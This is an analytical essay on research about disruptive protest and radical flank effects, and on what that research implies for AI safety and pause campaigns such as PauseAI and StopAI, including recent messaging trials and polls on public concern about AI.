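In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran a kind of controlled test that isn't possible with a motorway blockade. Two of them had also worked on *The Activist's Dilemma*.

The researchers first had about 1,100 people read about an animal rights group, and independently varied its agenda and its tactics. The agenda was either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. The tactics were either peaceful marches and teach-ins, or blocking traffic, dousing streets with blood and entrails and sometimes advocating violence. Everybody then read the same description of a different, moderate group. The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,650 people, using fictional climate groups. This time the radical activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property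 and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

When the radical group used radical tactics, such as throwing bottles at cars in the climate experiment, support for the moderate group rose by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments. Support for the radical group itself fell sharply, from 3.94 to 2.99 in the animal rights experiment, a loss about four times the size of the moderate group's gain. A radical agenda, such as ending all fossil fuel use within a year in the climate experiment, did not affect support for the moderate group in either experiment.

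Simpson and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect. Next to the stone-throwers, the moderate group looked less radical, so people felt closer to it and supported it more. The measurements fit this sequence, but the researchers did not manipulate the intermediate steps, so people may partly have identified with the group because they already supported it. They also warn that reading about two groups in quick succession makes a contrast effect more likely. The M25 questionnaire had the same weakness, so the two studies support each other less than they seem to.

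In his December 2022 article, Ozden wrote incorrectly that researchers had so far found the effect only for nonviolent radical flanks. The radical activists in these experiments had thrown stones or advocated violence, so the experiments are better evidence about violent groups than about nonviolent protesters, such as people who sit on motorway gantries.

Neither experiment showed any harm to the wider cause, but later researchers disagree about whether extreme protests cause such harm. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme protests reduced support for climate policies relative to a control condition, with larger losses for more extreme actions. It found no radical flank effect. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment with nearly the opposite result. Extreme protests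 turned people against the activists but left them more concerned about climate change, and more willing to act, than moderate protests did.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is somewhat more favourable to disruption. Ostarek analysed polls from the UK, Sweden and Germany and found that disruptive climate actions can shift voting intentions towards pro-climate parties, according to Social Change Lab's *Webinar · Do disruptive protests work?*. *Evidence for the effectiveness of large-scale disruptive protests* (2026) concluded that disruptive protests by Israel's pro-democracy movement had won over even some opponents. But that was a mass movement, and its success may not carry over to small groups of activists.

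### What scholars of protest think

Academics who study movements are much more favourable to disruption than the public is. Social Change Lab surveyed 120 of them, mostly political scientists and sociologists, for *An expert survey on social movements and protest*. They rated the strategic use of nonviolent disruption as the most important tactical factor in a movement's success, and 69% called it quite or very important. On a separate question, 69% also thought disruptive tactics could be effective for causes that already have high public awareness and support, such as climate change.

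In Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), scholars' answers varied with the cause. Only 30% thought disruption effective for issues that are well known but unpopular, such as opposition to vaccines. They were split on animal advocacy, with 48% calling disruptive protest at least somewhat effective and 42% at least somewhat ineffective. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive animal rights protests may worsen attitudes to animals in the short term, though the lab's later research suggests that the backlash fades.

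Even on climate, 45% of the scholars agreed that disruptive protests cause a backfire effect. Social Change Lab suggested that the scholars had different protests in mind, and the scholars did prefer actions aimed at governments or the fossil fuel industry.

Ozden told a Forum reader that the team had chosen its experts by listing about 100 academics whose papers it thought were good or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied, and the team also asked them to pass the survey to two or three colleagues, so more than half of the 120 experts probably came through recommendations. People who choose to study protest may be inclined to think it matters, so the percentages are a poor guide to what scholars in general believe. The differences between causes are more informative, because the same kind of expert gave all the answers.

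### Soup and sit-ins

In October 2022 two Just Stop Oil activists threw soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in the National Gallery in London, and the gallery soon confirmed that the painting was unharmed (Macaulay and Zammit, 2025). Video of the protest drew almost 50 million views on Twitter. Later that month Ozden published an essay, *Why I could be wrong about SoupGate*, and in *Waging Nonviolence* that December he was still undecided about attacks on art. He wondered whether a protest becomes too extreme when it has little "action logic", meaning that onlookers cannot see how it relates to its aim.

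His December article otherwise strongly defended radical tactics. Ozden argued that it hardly matters whether the public likes the protesters, and that there was little evidence of nonviolent radicals harming their movement. The second claim was too strong, because blocking highways was one of the tactics that reduced support for movements in experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, which his own team had cited that spring. He did acknowledge other drawbacks, including harsher protest laws and an Extinction Rebellion action that stopped commuter trains in a working-class part of London.

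By 2024 Ozden was writing more about activists' own judgement. In March he published *How can activists understand if their tactics are working?*, with a subtitle about why activists might ignore evidence. In November he argued in *Winning is underrated in grassroots movements* that campaigners lose heart and leave if they never win, so they should pick demands they can achieve. He still credited Extinction Rebellion with changing the debate, but thought groups with symbolic demands struggle to last.

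Ozden counted Just Stop Oil among his examples of winnable campaigns because the Labour Party had adopted the group's demand to end new oil and gas licences and confirmed the policy in government. Nadel thought it nearly impossible to trace such a decision to one group. Ozden also cited two ballot initiatives in Denver, one to ban slaughterhouses and one to ban fur sales. Voters rejected both a few days after the essay came out, and Ozden later added that perhaps they had not been winnable enough.

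His doubts had grown by the spring of 2025. In *Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements*, Ozden (2025) wrote that campaigners can find a precedent for almost any strategy, and that people who have been arrested several times for a tactic can find it very hard to admit they may have been wrong. He had stopped calling himself radical so that he could also consider compromise and gradual change.

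A commenter called D0TheMath thought this too humble, because others can learn why successful movements succeeded. The commenter argued that civil rights sit-ins worked because the protesters broke the laws they objected to. When police used violence against people for sitting in the wrong seat, film showed how cruel the law was and how much the protesters would endure to change it. D0TheMath concluded that throwing soup at a painting was counterproductive because it does none of this.

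Ozden replied that luck and timing matter as well, noting that Extinction Rebellion's founders had run very similar campaigns a year before its launch with little success. He also mentioned unfinished research in which illogical protests did not seem to do much more damage to public opinion than logical ones. The effect depended on how disruptive a protest was, and it seemed to be about the same for blocking an oil depot as for throwing soup. D0TheMath answered that neither tactic was likely to work, and that comparing two ineffective tactics would pick up mostly noise. Dickens thought the evidence on soup-throwing was very weak but, if anything, slightly positive.

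Later research only partly supports Ozden's reply. Commons Library's *Making a Scene and Making Sense* summarises a Social Change Lab report on protests by Just Stop Oil and Animal Rising (formerly Animal Rebellion). The researchers rated each protest for disruptiveness and logic, then compared the ratings with press coverage and donations. Illogical protests got more coverage, and coverage brought in donations. Each extra point of disruptiveness was associated with 64 more donations. One activist told Nadel's team that he had spent 36 hours locked to an oil tanker for nothing, while a friend's soup protest had kept the group in the news for months.

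But donors are mostly people who already sympathise, while Ozden's claim was about the wider public. Kylie Fuller of New York University and Robb Willer tested that claim in two UK experiments, which Social Change Lab presented in July 2025. They found that actions both disruptive and illogical reduced support for the group responsible. This is compatible with Ozden's view if the disruption caused the drop, and with D0TheMath's if the lack of logic did. The experiments also didn't test the comparison with sit-ins, since climate activists who block a road are rarely objecting to the traffic laws they break.

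## Applying the research to AI safety protests and pause advocacy

Pause advocates campaign to halt development of the most capable AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe. The main groups are PauseAI, which has organised in more than 15 countries since 2023, and PauseAI US, a separate organisation. Hardly any research on protest concerns AI, so both groups have to decide how much they can learn from other causes.

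Ozden has contributed little to this question. Early on, he suggested that protest might be useful for AI safety or existential risks, without taking a position on a pause. In March 2022, he and Glover wondered how much anyone could learn about animal welfare protests from climate protests, and warned that findings might not carry over to other countries, issues or periods.

### Precedents for every strategy

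In his April 2025 post on historical precedents, Ozden listed rival strategies and the examples campaigners use to support them. People who favour nonviolent disruption cite the Freedom Riders, who defied segregation on buses in the American South. People who favour patient organising cite Ella Baker and the NAACP, and those who prefer to lobby from inside cite the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, which helped pass the Civil Rights Acts of 1960 and 1964. All three examples come from the same movement, so its success cannot show which strategy was responsible. Campaigners also tend to leave out failures, such as democracy protests that end with a more authoritarian government.

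Most of the checks he proposed come from Julia Galef's book *The Scout Mindset*. He suggested that campaigners ask "must I believe it?" where they would normally ask "can I believe it?", and consider whether they would still trust a study they like if it had supported the other side. He also suggested they spend time with people who disagree, because progressive activists regularly overestimate how much of the country shares their views. For researchers, he recommended pre-registration, or literature reviews that fix in advance which studies count and how to weigh them. He told a reader at the time of the first draft of his own 2022 review that he and Glover had not searched for studies systematically, so that draft would have failed the last check.

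Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, replied that she wished effective altruists were more forgiving of the fact that "there isn't a great literature I can just follow". She bases most decisions on her own model of the world. She expects local conditions, the particulars of AI and her own leadership style to matter more than which approach is best in general.

This is closer to Ozden's position than it sounds, because he also thought context probably matters more than lessons from earlier movements. But relying on a personal model doesn't avoid the bias he described, because a campaigner can be as selective about her own impressions as about history, and her impressions are harder for other people to check. Saying beforehand what result would change the plan would help in both cases. Another reader suggested that groups may weigh their options carefully in private and then project confidence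 in public, because politics is adversarial. If so, donors can't tell from a group's public statements whether it has weighed its options.

### The mobilisation gap

Ozden's successors have tried to provide some of the literature Elmore lacked. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) described a small field, mostly in the Global North and divided between people who work on present harms, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, and people who want to prevent extinction. They recommended better coordination, more infrastructure and funding that supports decentralised public campaigning.

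They also reported that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1% of global AI funding. Almost any campaign has far less money than the industry it opposes, so this figure is little help in judging what an extra donation would achieve. The division in the field may also do less damage than expected. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, and found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. The two camps can still compete for donors and politicians' time.

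*Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), a Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence, listed five things a movement needs: grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and a political opening. According to the article, people were still "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it" and no trigger event had happened yet. It also said that trigger events mostly amplify existing movements, which is an argument for organising before a disaster.

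The article is less careful with history. It says activists forced San Francisco to ban facial recognition because they were angry about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom the software had misidentified. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before police arrested Williams in January 2020. Ozden had warned about this kind of convenient precedent two months before the article appeared.

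Nadel's Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, described the central problem as a "mobilisation gap" between widespread public concern about AI and the small number of people who act on it. Polls from 2026 show this concern. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64% of US adults held that view, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, found overwhelming support for more active regulation.

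It is less clear how much people care. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) wrote for 80,000 Hours that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". *UK Compass* gives a more optimistic picture, describing views on AI as increasingly shaping how people vote. But it is easy to tell a pollster that AI affects your vote, so Wiblin could be right even if many people say it.

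Similar gaps between support and action exist outside AI. In a later Social Change Lab study, 83% of British adults agreed that everyone should be able to protest on issues they care about, yet few people do anything to defend that right. The practical question is whether campaigners can narrow the gap.

### Which harms move people to act

In March 2026 Social Change Lab published a pre-registered trial with 3,467 British adults. The team randomly assigned people to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. It ranked the harms on an index, where environmental harms came first with 100 and human extinction came last with 14. Job losses scored 58 and damage to human relationships 38.

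The index compares the harms with one another, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers took action. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. That total combines people who read about different harms, so it cannot show which message persuaded them, but it shows that many people will take an easy step when offered one.

A separate test with 1,063 people produced a similar result on extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise people. It is less clear which theme works best, because jobs were only middling in the British trial and the ranking may shift with the news. Social Change Lab's team noticed more anger about child safety in people's written answers in the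 week when the scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked.

But an average across the population is a poor guide to who will join a protest movement. If a warning about extinction turned one adult in 10,000 into a committed activist, it could produce 5,500 activists among Britain's roughly 55 million adults, many times more than have attended any AI safety protest there. A trial of 3,467 people would probably include none of them. The trial is better evidence about petitions and letters, which need large numbers of mildly interested people, than about recruiting organisers.

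Politicians may also respond differently from the public. ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs legislators about extinction risk, has persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly.

Measuring action as well as attitudes was a good decision. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used AI chatbots to persuade 14,779 people on various issues. The chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points in one case, but the researchers found no correlation between their effects on attitudes and on behaviour. A message that makes people more worried about AI may therefore not make them act.

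Social Change Lab found a similar mismatch in a trial about the right to protest. In *Messaging strategies to inspire public support for the right to protest*, Ostarek, Rogers and colleagues (2026) gave 3,493 British adults one of five kinds of message or an unrelated text. All five improved attitudes to protest rights. Only messages with examples of successful protests led more people to click through to a real petition or a tool for contacting their MP, and the increase was two percentage points. Those messages also had the smallest effect on attitudes.

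That trial was not about AI, but it suggests a possible gap in the earlier one, which compared harms. In the October study, 73% of people thought protest rarely or never makes a difference. If the same people think nobody can stop AI, hearing about a more frightening or familiar harm may not be enough to persuade them. PauseAI regards this fatalism as one of the main obstacles to a pause.

Ostarek and colleagues advise campaigners to lead with concrete, preferably local, victories. This advice is in tension with Ozden's warning about cherry-picked history. Campaigners can follow both if they use success stories to recruit people and better evidence to choose their strategy, but a group that keeps repeating its favourite victories may come to believe that they prove its method works.

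### Could a mass movement backfire?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, opposes building a mass movement for AI safety because he fears that other interests would capture its aims. The message trials strengthen this objection, because the harms that recruit most people are not the ones that pause advocates most want to prevent. Someone who joins because of a data centre's water use may be satisfied when the company builds it elsewhere. IPPR, a British think tank, has described a growing coalition of people worried about extreme risks, copyright and children's safety. IPPR itself proposes that government steer AI towards public benefit, which is very different from a pause.

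*From Catastrophic to Concrete* replies that everyday concerns can make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for structural measures that also reduce the larger risks. Britain's Online Safety Act offers some precedent. Public anger about the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful posts on Instagram, helped produce a law with much wider duties for online platforms. But this is one successful case, chosen with hindsight, and the Act regulates the same companies that people were angry with. Concern about electricity bills would lead less directly to support for limits on training the most advanced models.

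PauseAI's alternative is to keep the movement focused on a single demand, a pause secured by a binding international treaty. That should make the movement harder to capture, but it means giving up the messages that did best in the trials.

Leicht also objects that AI policy changes quickly, so a movement could still be campaigning for a measure after experts have abandoned it. A simple demand should last longer than a detailed one, such as a rule tied to a particular amount of computing power. PauseAI describes the pause as a means to an end and says it would support a better policy if one appeared. But its members may not accept the change if they joined specifically to win a pause.

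A global treaty also fits badly with Ozden's advice to choose winnable demands. PauseAI answers that organised voters would help any serious safety policy, including more modest ones. At the group's conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. Her request shows why a politician might want a movement, though one sympathetic politician is weak evidence of what others want.

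Leicht's third concern is that the movement would look manufactured, as if wealthy donors had paid for the appearance of public anger. PauseAI can point to its local volunteers and a total budget of under $600,000 in about three years. But many supporters want to spend much more. Gates (2026) argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the chance to slow AI down will probably be short and that new money would be useful within "weeks, not months". Gates has a stake in the question, having founded a grassroots AI group. A sudden increase in funding from a few donors would help these groups grow, but it would also give opponents better grounds for calling the movement manufactured. Funding many local groups, as Rogers and colleagues recommend, might reduce the problem if those groups can choose their own aims, though that freedom would make it harder to keep everyone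 focused on a pause.

### From climate marches to AI marches

PauseAI's London march in February 2026 drew about 300 people at its peak, and the group called it the largest AI safety protest so far. The best studies of protest cover much larger events, and Dickens considered this difference in scale their main limitation.

In the Black Lives Matter study, Dickens found an effect of 3.3 percentage points for each 1% of the population that protested. If that effect shrank in proportion to turnout, a protest by 1,000 people in Britain would move roughly one vote in 20,000. Even this estimate may be too high, because the study failed its placebo tests and no large British party supports a pause.

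Small protests can matter in other ways, mainly through news coverage and pressure on politicians. Extinction Rebellion is the more relevant comparison because it also began as a small group. It probably spent more in the UK in its first ten months than PauseAI has spent worldwide in three years, so PauseAI's slower growth could reflect a lack of money. It could also be typical, since even Ozden thought a new group was very unlikely to reach Extinction Rebellion's scale.

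Some conditions look favourable for AI campaigners. In their early review, Ozden and Glover found some evidence that protesters are more likely to succeed when the public already agrees with them and when legislation is at an early stage. Majorities already want tighter control of AI, and many governments have yet to settle their rules. Ozden and Glover also found that politicians pay particular attention to the size of a protest and the range of groups taking part, but AI safety protests are still small.

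A few activists have tried disruption instead. In August 2026 a San Francisco court sent Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, to jail for helping to blockade OpenAI's entrance. She had organised the blockade with two other members of StopAI and refused to leave when police broke it up. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) describes her as the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. The physicist Max Tegmark called the trial farcical, while the district attorney welcomed the verdict as a rejection of protests that endanger the public.

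The blockade's target was easy to understand, unlike a painting in a gallery, so the British experiments on disruptive and illogical protests are not direct evidence against it. The case for a positive radical flank effect is also hard to apply to AI protests. Nearly everyone in the M25 survey claimed to know of Just Stop Oil, but StopAI can only make PauseAI look moderate to people who know about both.

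AI protests grew in the second half of 2026. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that about 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on 21 November, more than three times the turnout in February. PauseAI had warned earlier in the year that its money would last only until October.

On 5 December hundreds more marched through central London behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Extinction Rebellion organised the march with Pull The Plug UK, and the protesters wanted urgent regulation and a halt to the expansion of data centres. Environmental messages like theirs had done best in Social Change Lab's trial. But halting data centre expansion is a different demand from PauseAI's treaty, and it's unclear from the turnout how many of the marchers would support both.
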